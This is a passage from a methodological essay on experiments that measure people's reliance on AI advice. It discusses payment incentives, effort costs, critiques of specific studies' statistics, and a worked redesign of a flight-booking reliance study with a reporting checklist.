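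The results of the reward experiment make sense with amounts like these. Suppose checking a maze feels like 2 cents' worth of work. Checking isn't worthwhile for a 1-cent reward, even if the AI is certainly wrong. For a 50-cent reward, checking is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 4 percentage points. So a participant who accepts wrong answers in the 1-cent half and catches them in the 50-cent half may be deciding correctly in both.

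Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly changed the effort needed to reject an AI suggestion. Their 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong, so rejecting a suggestion took more work than accepting it. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants. Reading the table took the same effort in both groups, so the extra step must have affected how carefully people looked or what they did once they noticed an error. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

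It matters who bears these costs. In the earlier example, a participant who earned 6 pence for a right answer and valued her effort at 0.6 pence could sensibly accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points between her chance of being right and the AI's. If she worked for a company that lost 50 pence for each wrong label, and the company weighed that loss against the same effort, it would accept a gap of only 1.2 points.

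When the gap is 5 points, she is right to accept by her own payoffs, but the company has good reason to want her not to. A researcher who calls this overreliance is judging her by the company's payoffs. That may be the right standard, especially if a wrong label could hurt someone, but the researcher should say so. The company could also pay her more for being right, or pay her for the effort.

### Paying people to solve cases themselves

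Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for their effort. They divided 180 participants equally among three payment schemes and gave each person five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with the AI's answer and a rough indication of the AI's confidence. Participants could accept the answer or click to sort the photograph themselves.

| Scheme | Any right answer | Bonus for clicking "solve" and being right |
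|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50% |

The most anyone could earn from answers was £1.80 under each scheme.

The time limit made accepting the AI's answers attractive under the standard scheme. When they set the bonuses, Holstein and colleagues assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds and that people and the AI are each right half the time. On those assumptions, someone who solves every image finishes 15 and earns 45 pence, while someone who always accepts the AI's answer can finish all 30 and earn 90 pence.

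With a bonus θ for solving, the acceptance rule becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β).

Here P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the participant would be right. A bonus of λ ÷ P_H offsets the effort of solving. If solving feels like 0.6 pence of work and the participant has a 50% chance of being right, this bonus is 1.2 pence, well below the bonuses in the experiment. Too large a bonus creates the opposite problem. Suppose the AI is 70% likely to be right. Under the fixed bonus, accepting its answer earns 2.1 pence on average, while solving earns 3 pence, or 2.4 after subtracting the effort, so the participant has an incentive to reject the better answer. Clicking "solve" and entering the AI's answer earns even more, 4.2 pence on average, for a little extra clicking.

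The next table shows the results for each kind of image, with ten images of each kind.

| Images | Accepted: standard | Fixed | Targeted | Right: standard | Fixed | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI about equal | 49% | 18% | 32% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| AI better | 73% | 30% | 52% | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| People better | 22% | 15% | 13% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Overall, as reported | 51% | 13% | 20% | 64% | 63% | 65% |

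Both bonuses reduced acceptance everywhere, including on the images where the AI was better. Accuracy on those images didn't fall, though, so many people probably clicked "solve" and then copied the AI's answer. Cases in which people chose to solve an image and then gave the same answer as the AI rose from 17% under the standard scheme to 32% under the targeted bonus and 45% under the fixed one. Some of these people may have reached that answer independently, but several participants said they copied the AI this way for the money. A low acceptance rate under the bonus schemes is therefore poor evidence that people relied less on the AI.

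The statistics behind the reported accuracy gain are also faulty. Holstein and colleagues found that people under the targeted bonus were about 1 percentage point more accurate overall than people under the standard scheme. They report an effect size of d = 0.09 (9% of a standard deviation) and a test statistic of t = 5.04. For two groups of n people each, t should be about d × √(n ÷ 2). With 60 people in each group, that is 0.09 × √30, or about 0.5, which is far from statistically significant. An effect this small would need more than 6,000 people in each group to produce a t of 5.04.

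The cause is probably the way they weighted participants. A participant who answered 25 images with 64% accuracy would get a weight of 25 ÷ (0.64 × 0.36), or about 109. Sixty such participants would have a total weight of about 6,500. A program that treated each weight as a number of participants would produce roughly the reported result.

The overall drop in acceptance is still very clear under the same formula, with t around 9 for the fixed bonus and 7 for the targeted one. The accuracy gains are less clear, with t only about 1.4 even where people were better than the AI and the targeted bonus seemed to help most. The weighting also distorts some of the averages, because it gives most influence to people who almost always or almost never accepted. For example, the three acceptance rates under the targeted bonus average 33%, but the reported overall rate is 20%.

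People under the targeted bonus also finished fewer images, 23.6 on average compared with 25.4 under the standard scheme. Multiplying these averages by the reported accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers each, compared with 16.3. Since an unanswered image earned nothing, just like a wrong answer, the targeted bonus seems to have produced no gain in the number of right answers, which determined basic pay.

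### Larger bonuses for accuracy

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people use an AI more carefully when more depends on it. Participants looked at images of imaginary creatures and decided whether each had a bone disease, recognizable by at least two symptoms. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right on 28. Johnson kept data from 52 people.

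The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink as their accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. They expected a bonus of £4.50, which would shrink as their accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. Everyone actually received £4.50.

The raised-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI but were no more accurate, and they went along with more of its mistakes. This was the opposite of what Johnson had predicted. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the median participant in the raised-stakes group stuck with that answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, although the difference was just short of statistical significance.

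The two groups faced different decision problems as well as different amounts of money. If the bonus fell evenly to zero between the cut-offs, someone who always followed the AI, and so was right 70% of the time, would earn about £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. The raised-stakes group therefore had a much stronger reason to look for the AI's mistakes, but may not have known it. They had seen the AI make six mistakes in 20 practice cases, but the AI's first six answers in the main task were all correct.

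The story may also have conflicted with the payment rule. The bonus counted a missed disease and a false alarm equally, but someone who took the story seriously might think that missing a fatal disease is much worse, and so accept a doubtful "disease" prediction. Johnson's overreliance measure would count this as a mistake whenever the creature turned out to be healthy.

Johnson also reports that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the estimates suggest that extra time made almost no difference in that group. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer went with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. In the raised-stakes group, the corresponding odds ratio is 3.09 × 0.32, or about 0.99. The sample was so small that even this difference between the groups needs to be replicated.

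In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a larger reward for more realistic work. Raters, working either alone or with a fact-checking AI, checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. In the bonus groups, raters who made at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay.

The bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the sentences that the fact-checking AI was least sure about. Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time without it and 72.4% with it. The bonus slowed raters down. It also seems to have helped unaided raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though that result was only just significant.

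A third set of raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Even with the bonus, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong. Jain and colleagues conclude that paying for accuracy did not reduce overreliance. Each group had different people, and the assisted raters with a bonus worked a week later than the others, so small differences between groups mean little.

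An all-or-nothing bonus is also a weak incentive for many people. A rater who is right 69% of the time has about a 40% chance of reaching 80% over six ratings, but only about a 13% chance over thirty. To win the bonus, that rater would have done better to stop early than to keep working carefully. Raters who thought 80% was out of reach had no financial reason to improve.

### A charge for wrong answers

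In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Others had no money at stake.

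| Experiment | AI's answer | Declined: no stakes → stakes | Right: no stakes → stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once (812 people) | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Rule repeated for every question (843) | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Rule repeated, AI's answer always shown (853) | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
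| | Always shown | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Money made people with access to the AI more accurate in all three experiments. Where they could choose whether to consult it, money also made them do so less often. When the rule appeared with every question, for example, they consulted it on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. Money also led people to decline slightly more questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect on declining, but they found no sign of that.

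People who used the AI still did badly under the payment rule. In the experiment with repeated reminders, those with access to it got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over six questions. People without the AI lost about 3 cents in total, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

With these payoffs, a participant should answer whenever she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that giving up "I don't know" for the AI's answers can't be sensible delegation, because those answers were usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked the questions to make the AI fail. Several leading models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of the six correctly, so it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to answer correctly.

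People's confidence ratings support the same conclusion. In the only experiment with money that collected them, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average and declined 2% of questions. People without it rated theirs at 37.7 and declined 21%. If the ratings roughly reflect how likely people thought they were to be right, people without the AI answered too often given their confidence. People with the AI chose sensibly given theirs, so any mistake they made was in being too confident.

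The results show that access to an AI's answers changes people's willingness to answer, but they can't show that people without stakes should have declined to answer more often, because those people lost nothing by answering wrongly.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that payment has limits. They gave people reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant was right. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. A later experiment added feedback and a payment for each problem, but the wrong assistant still lowered accuracy. Because the experiment added both at once, it can't separate their effects.

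### Why the results differ

Larger rewards did not consistently produce larger responses in these experiments. Fogliato and colleagues doubled the reward for one answer relative to the other, a difference of 18 cents a case, and saw no response. Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents a question and saw several responses. When Jain and colleagues offered an extra hour's pay, participants worked more slowly but no better overall.

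Whether extra effort can improve the answer probably matters more. Anyone with enough patience can trace a route through a maze and see that the AI's exit is wrong. Studying a defendant's profile for longer won't reveal whether police will arrest the defendant again, and the AI in that experiment was right on only 66% of its test cases. In the film experiments, trying harder couldn't make people remember a uniform, but they could easily decline to answer or ignore the AI.

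Larger rewards might well increase reliance if effort doesn't help and the AI is good. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) found this in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, in which almost 1,500 people estimated prices. People worked longer and used the AI's advice more when their pay depended on their own performance or on a tournament than when it was fixed. Their earlier summary, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts this with experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives seemed to make people work harder on their own instead of using a helpful formula.

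The acceptance rule can't explain an increase like this, because a larger reward makes effort matter less and so can only reduce acceptance. But the rule assumes that accepting is the easy option, and someone who has already made her own estimate has to reconsider it, and perhaps admit that it was worse, before she uses the AI's. Suppose she would give up 1 penny to avoid doing that, and the AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be right. With 6 pence at stake, switching gains her 0.6 pence on average, so it isn't worth it. With 50 pence at stake, it gains her 5 pence on average, so she should switch. A larger reward can therefore reduce reliance when people haven't yet made their own estimate and increase it when they have.

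People also have to understand what the payoffs imply, which is harder than remembering them. A participant can know that one right answer earns 36 cents and the other 18 without realizing that the first earns more on average even when it has only a 40% chance of being right. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether people remembered the rewards, and nearly all did. Also asking which answer earns more on average at 40% could have distinguished people who couldn't work it out from those who could but preferred to say what they thought would happen. Stating the threshold on the screen might change the first group's answers, but it would be unlikely to change the answers of people who were never trying to maximize their pay.

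## A reliance experiment specified from start to finish

Researchers can prevent many of these problems before they recruit anyone. The imaginary flight study that Hullman and colleagues designed to be flawed is a good one to repair because it looks careful at first. 500 people each make 20 decisions about whether to book a flight. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each wrong decision. Everyone sees the flight's details, the AI's prediction and the ambiguous confidence score described earlier, and one group also sees how much each detail contributed to the prediction. Participants read that the AI is 80% accurate on these flights, but not how often flights are late. The group with explanations accepts more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

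Hullman and colleagues repair the information that participants receive. Repairing the experiment fully also means changing the claim, the trials, the pay and the analysis. The numbers in the repaired version are hypothetical.

### Rebuilding the flight study

The first step is to specify the claim, because "explanations promote overreliance" could mean merely that people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. The rebuilt study therefore tests whether explanations make people accept advice that they had good reason to reject, given what they knew. It also reports the effect on their expected earnings, so that readers don't mistake a general increase in acceptance for harm.

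The state is whether the flight is late, defined as leaving more than 15 minutes after its scheduled time. Without a stated cut-off, a participant might correctly expect a ten-minute delay, decline to book and lose money. The actions are to book or not to book, and participants read that a "delay" prediction is advice not to book. This rules out different interpretations of the wording as an explanation for their choices.

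A right decision earns 10 cents and a wrong one earns nothing. The two errors still cost the same, so the threshold is still a 50% chance of delay, but participants no longer lose money they already have. Kaur and colleagues suggest that penalties can raise the stakes because people dislike losses, but warn that heavy ones may discourage people from taking part. Because the payoffs are stated, participants don't have to decide for themselves how bad a delay is, and one who turns down flights because she hates delays is departing from the rule.

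The payoffs stay on the screen throughout. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money did not significantly affect how often people declined to answer until the payment rule appeared before every question. The researchers also stopped asking for confidence ratings at that point, so the reminders may not be the whole reason, but they are easy to include.

Each participant's trials are 40 flights that a computer draws at random from a large pool. Half are domestic and half international, and half of each kind leave late. Because participants get different sets, one unusual set of flights can't produce the result. In a pilot study, people and the AI disagree about 12 flights in 40, six of each kind. The AI is right on 80% of the domestic disagreements but only 40% of the international ones, where airport notices that the AI doesn't read help people more.

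The researchers must then decide what to tell participants. The clearer confidence score that Hullman and colleagues recommend would make the problem solvable. But if the score never falls below 50%, the two errors carry the same penalty, and participants have no information that the AI lacks, the best policy is to follow the AI on every flight. Nobody could then rely on it too much, so the study couldn't test its claim.

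The rebuilt study drops the score. Participants read that half the flights leave late, that the AI predicts 80% of all flights correctly, and that when it disagreed with earlier participants, it was right on 8 in 10 domestic flights and 4 in 10 international ones. As in the earlier example with these rates, an ideal user follows the AI only on domestic flights. Participants no longer have to guess the rates, so different guesses can't explain their behaviour. But the rates describe the average participant, and someone whose first answers show that she is unusually good at spotting delays might be right to reject more advice.

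The explanations shouldn't change what an ideal user does. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation derived from the case details and the prediction adds nothing for someone who already makes perfect use of both. If the explanations revealed other information, such as a weather reading only the AI had, the two groups would face different decision problems.

Participants judge all 40 flights alone before they see any predictions, then judge them again with the AI, so that agreeing with the AI from the start isn't mistaken for relying on it. A correct first answer also earns 10 cents, because otherwise a participant in a hurry could click any answer and wait for the AI, creating disagreements that don't reflect the participant's judgment.

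Everyone also receives a fixed fee, and the researchers pay exactly what they promised. If online workers suspect that everyone will get the same bonus whatever they decide, they are no longer solving the problem that the researchers analyze.

Participants answer comprehension questions before the trials, to rule out misunderstanding as a cause of the results. Some questions ask for the payoffs and the AI's record. Another describes a made-up case in which an AI is right in 3 out of 10 disagreements about trains, and asks which answer is more likely to earn 10 cents. This tests whether participants can use a rate without telling them what to do about flights. They answer before the computer assigns them to groups, so the explanations can't affect who fails. The researchers report results with and without the people who failed twice.

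Finally, before they see any data, the researchers write down how they will score decisions. They will score each choice by its expected payoff, regardless of what happened to the flight.

| Disagreement about | Follow the AI | Keep first answer | Cost of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic flight | 8 cents | 2 cents | 6 cents |
| An international flight | 4 cents | 6 cents | 2 cents |

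This rules out luck, and it can reverse the flawed study's conclusion. Suppose people without explanations accept the AI's advice in 70% of domestic disagreements and people with them accept it in 90%, while both groups accept it in half of the international ones. Explanations have then raised expected earnings by about 7 cents without increasing acceptance of the advice people should reject. The original researchers would still call this overreliance, because the share of wrong advice that people accept in disagreements rises from 55% to 60%.

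The overall reliance level would be misleading here too, because it rises from 60% to 70% when the ideal is 50%. Using Guo and colleagues' method, the reliance loss doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 cents, while the discrimination loss falls from 14.4 to 4.8 cents. Reporting only the reliance loss would make the explanations seem harmful, even though they helped people.

### Simulating participants before recruiting any

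Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an ideal participant before collecting data. A short program can draw 40 flights at the rates above, generate a first answer and an AI prediction for each, apply a fixed strategy and add up the pay. Averaging the pay over thousands of runs gives the expected earnings. In this example, they can also be worked out by hand, assuming that the participant and the AI are right on an average of 24.8 of the 28 flights where they agree.

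| Strategy for the final decisions | Right, of 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 29.6 | $2.96 |
| Flip a coin at each disagreement | 30.8 | $3.08 |
| Always follow the AI | 32.0 | $3.20 |
| Ideal user | 33.2 | $3.32 |

Perfect case-by-case judgment again raises accuracy in disagreements from 60% to 70%, so the reward for it is

12 disagreements × (0.70 − 0.60) × $0.10 = $0.12

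over the whole study, or one cent per disagreement. If thinking about a disagreement feels like more than a cent's worth of work, the sensible policy is to accept everything the AI recommends. The researchers would then record a reliance level of 100% against an ideal of 50%, and they would have caused the overreliance themselves.

The researchers can also use simulation to estimate how many people the study needs. Hullman and colleagues say the study should at least be able to distinguish between an ideal participant who uses the signals and one who doesn't. If the researchers compared actual earnings, they would need roughly 65 people per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing ideal users from people who always follow the AI. If explanations closed only a quarter of the earnings gap between those two groups, the researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to detect the improvement.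 Scoring decisions by their expected payoffs should reduce these numbers, because it removes the chance variation in individual flights' outcomes.

### Making careful judgment worth the effort

Some well-regarded experiments have weak incentives like this. Wu and colleagues calculated what an ideal participant would earn with and without looking at the charts in two studies of data visualization. Both studies had won awards for rigorous design, and Jessica Hullman, who is also one of the critics, co-wrote them.

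In the first study, from 2021, participants decided whether to pay to add a new player to a fantasy sports team. Someone who made the same choice every time could expect to earn about $1.66, and someone who used the charts perfectly could expect $2.17. Wu and colleagues considered that gain of 51 cents, or 31%, a reasonable incentive.

In the second study, from 2018, people used bus arrival forecasts to decide when to leave for the stop, under one of three payment schemes. Over 40 trials, perfect use of the forecasts earned only 6, 28 or 4 cents more than the best fixed departure time, depending on the scheme. People could average between 90% and 96% of the maximum without looking at the display. The original paper reported that about 80% of decisions made with one of the best displays earned more than 90% of the maximum, which is less impressive given that baseline.

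Some researchers doubt that paying participants for performance makes any difference. Hullman and colleagues reply that one should expect no difference when participants gain so little from using the information.

There are several ways to strengthen the incentive in the flight study.

| Payment for final decisions | Always follow the AI | Ideal user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per right answer | $3.20 | $3.32 | $0.12 |
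| $1 per right answer | $32.00 | $33.20 | $1.20 |
| 25 cents per right answer beyond the first 20 | $3.00 | $3.30 | $0.30 |
| 10 cents per right answer, more informative trials | $2.74 | $3.46 | $0.72 |
| $4 if one randomly drawn answer is right | $3.20 on average | $3.32 on average | $0.12 on average |

Raising the reward to a dollar works but wastes money, because most of it pays for answers that nearly everyone gets right. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting an amount that almost everyone would earn. Even people who keep every first answer will almost never get fewer than 20 flights right, so the researchers can stop paying for the first 20 and more than double the rate for the rest. The cut-off must stay low because, if it were 32, a participant who expected to fall short would have little reason to try, as with the all-or-nothing bonuses described earlier.

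Choosing more informative flights helps much more than adding flights of the same kind, because the added flights leave the gain per disagreement at one cent. The fourth row assumes that the researchers select flights so that 24 of the 40 produce disagreements, and that the AI is right in 90% of the domestic ones and 20% of the international ones. A participant who always follows the AI is then right in 55% of disagreements, and one who uses it ideally is right in 85%. The researchers have to tell participants these new rates. The selected flights also no longer resemble a typical sample, so the results are weaker evidence of how often people misuse an AI in ordinary life.

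A prize lottery makes the stakes look bigger. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), for example, told participants that five of them would win either $10 or $100. Their points on one randomly chosen question set the percentage chance of the larger prize, so 70 points gave a 70% chance of $100.

If participants in the flight study earn $4 when one randomly drawn final decision is right, someone who always follows the AI has an 80% chance of the prize and an ideal user has an 83% chance. The three-percentage-point difference is worth 12 cents on average, as before.

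A lottery may still be worth using. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods*, explain that paying for only some choices can prevent hedging. In the flight study, a cautious participant who is paid for both answers could change her answer after seeing the advice to make sure that one of them pays. The evidence on payment methods is mixed, but Charness and colleagues conclude that paying for a subset of choices or people is at least as effective as paying for everything. This supports using a lottery for convenience, but it gives no reason to expect that a lottery will fix a task in which careful judgment earns almost nothing.

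The best option here is to combine two of the remedies, using the more informative flights and paying 40 cents for each right answer beyond the first 20. Always following the AI then earns about $2.95 and ideal use earns $5.83, a gain of $2.88, or 12 cents per disagreement. The drawback is that someone who keeps every first answer now has about a 4% chance of getting fewer than 20 right.

### When a complete specification misses the question

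In the election study described earlier, participants earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins, but their votes don't affect the result. Hullman and colleagues add that the instructions leave this unclear, so some participants might assume that their votes count, as they would in a real election.

Charging participants to vote and explaining how the simulation works would fully specify the decision problem, but turnout would then measure confusion rather than political engagement. Telling participants the result after each election wouldn't help either, because they might learn that voting was pointless.

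A simulation would reveal this before the study began, because a participant who ignored the forecast would earn as much as one who used it perfectly. To make the forecast useful, the researchers could let each vote affect the result in a very small simulated electorate. Suppose voting costs 2 cents, and one vote raises the candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points in a close race and 2 points in a lopsided one. If a win pays the participant 25 cents more than a loss, the vote is worth 5 cents in the close race and half a cent in the lopsided one. Participants then earn the most by voting only in close races, so a display that helps them recognize those races will raise their earnings.

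That experiment could show which display communicates closeness best, but not which would get people to vote, because most people don't vote to earn a few cents. The rebuilt flight study has a similar limit, because it tests whether explanations persuade people to accept advice after they have read how often such advice is wrong, which travellers rarely know.

### Fair pay and the reasons for it

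In Kaur and colleagues' five-step guide to designing pay, researchers identify what the incentives are for, set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the scheme, and consider how it may have affected the results. For the bonus, they choose an amount, a type, a measure of performance, and a rule that turns performance into money. Kaur and colleagues recommend pilot studies to find out how long the task takes and whether the pay seems fair.

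Kaur and colleagues try the guide on a study of trip planning with an AI, which paid £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer. Bonuses added an average of only 44 pence an hour. They consider paying more for right answers when the AI is wrong, but decide against it because the researchers wanted to observe reliance without encouraging a particular kind. Another reason to avoid such a bonus is that it would change how much reliance is appropriate. If those answers earned double, participants in a yes-or-no task should follow the AI only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

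Fair pay also limits the use of bonuses. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) reports a fixed payment of £3 for about 25 minutes, or £7.20 an hour. The recruitment platform Prolific required at least £6 an hour and recommended £9. Half of the participants could expect a bonus, which raised average earnings to £13.20 an hour, but the other half still received less than the recommended rate. A fixed fee that is fair without any bonus avoids this problem, and is most important when a lottery leaves most participants without a bonus.

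Explanations take time to read, so a fee that is fair for the group without them may be too low for the group that sees them. Paying the slower group more would give the groups different incentives. The simplest solution is to base everyone's fee on the slower group's time.

The economist Gneezy argues that experimenters in his field have become too attached to their rules, including the use of incentives, and should adapt them to the context. Reliance researchers who can't afford performance pay could, for example, pay participants a flat fee and tell them the scoring rule.

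Kaur and colleagues' reporting template covers the purpose of the incentives, the base rate of pay and the reason for it, average and median earnings, the maximum bonus, and how performance determined the bonus. Used alone, it would leave out much of the decision problem, including how common each state was and what participants knew about the AI.

### Experts and open-ended answers

Researchers can first ask experts how they value the possible outcomes, then build the scoring rule from the answers, as suggested earlier. They can't expect radiologists to treat the payoffs as realistic after arbitrarily assigning 10 cents to a missed cancer.

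Suppose the researchers ask three radiologists how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to avoid one missed cancer, and the radiologists answer 4, 9 and 19. These answers imply that they would order a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 20%, 10% and 5%, respectively. For a patient with a 15% chance, the first would not order a biopsy and the other two would. The researchers could use the middle answer in the experiment and tell participants that they lose nine points for a missed cancer and one for an unnecessary biopsy. Because the radiologists disagree, the researchers should also report whether their conclusion holds at the other two ratios.

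Chatbots present a different difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. In the first experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the live chatbot also failed to respond to about 10% of requests. For a replication, they prepared three wrong answers to each question and showed one at random, which gave them control over what participants saw. To judge reliance as well, researchers could prepare right and wrong answers in known proportions and tell participants the proportions.

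Long answers are harder to score. An answer about a rental contract might contain ten claims, eight of them correct, so accepting all of it would be partly right and partly wrong. Researchers can have lawyers grade each claim in advance and let participants accept or check the claims one at a time. They can also offer other paid work, so that time spent checking costs participants money. Suppose participants could earn 10 cents in the minute it takes to check a claim, and checking always catches an error if there is one, which saves them 50 cents. They should then check any claim that is more than 20% likely to be wrong. This threshold defines "adequate verification", at least for people who find the two kinds of work equally tiring.

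Some tasks have no right answer. For example, Kaur and colleagues also apply their guide to a study of how people judge the harm done by automated decisions about hate speech. They suggest paying a bonus for passing comprehension checks, not for giving particular judgments. The bonus encourages careful reading, but without a right answer, the study can't show that people rely on the AI too much. It can still describe their judgments.

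### What a paper should report

Missing details left Hullman and colleagues unable to classify some of the studies in their survey. Even with access to additional materials from the bus study, Wu and colleagues could reproduce its expected payoffs only to within 100 of the coins that participants earned, while perfect use of the display was worth between 69 and 93 coins a trial. A paper that makes a claim about reliance should report:

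- the exact claim, and what result would have counted against it
- the possible states and actions, and what counts as following the AI
- the payoff for every combination of action and state, and whose costs it represents
- how the researchers selected the trials, with the base rate and the AI's accuracy on them
- the full instructions and screens for each group
- when participants gave their own answers, and whether those answers earned money
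- the comprehension questions, the pass rates and any exclusions
- the baseline, the benchmark and the gain from perfect use, in points or money
- the fixed fee, the bonus rule, and average and median hourly pay
- the scoring rule used in the analysis, and any other error costs for which the conclusion holds
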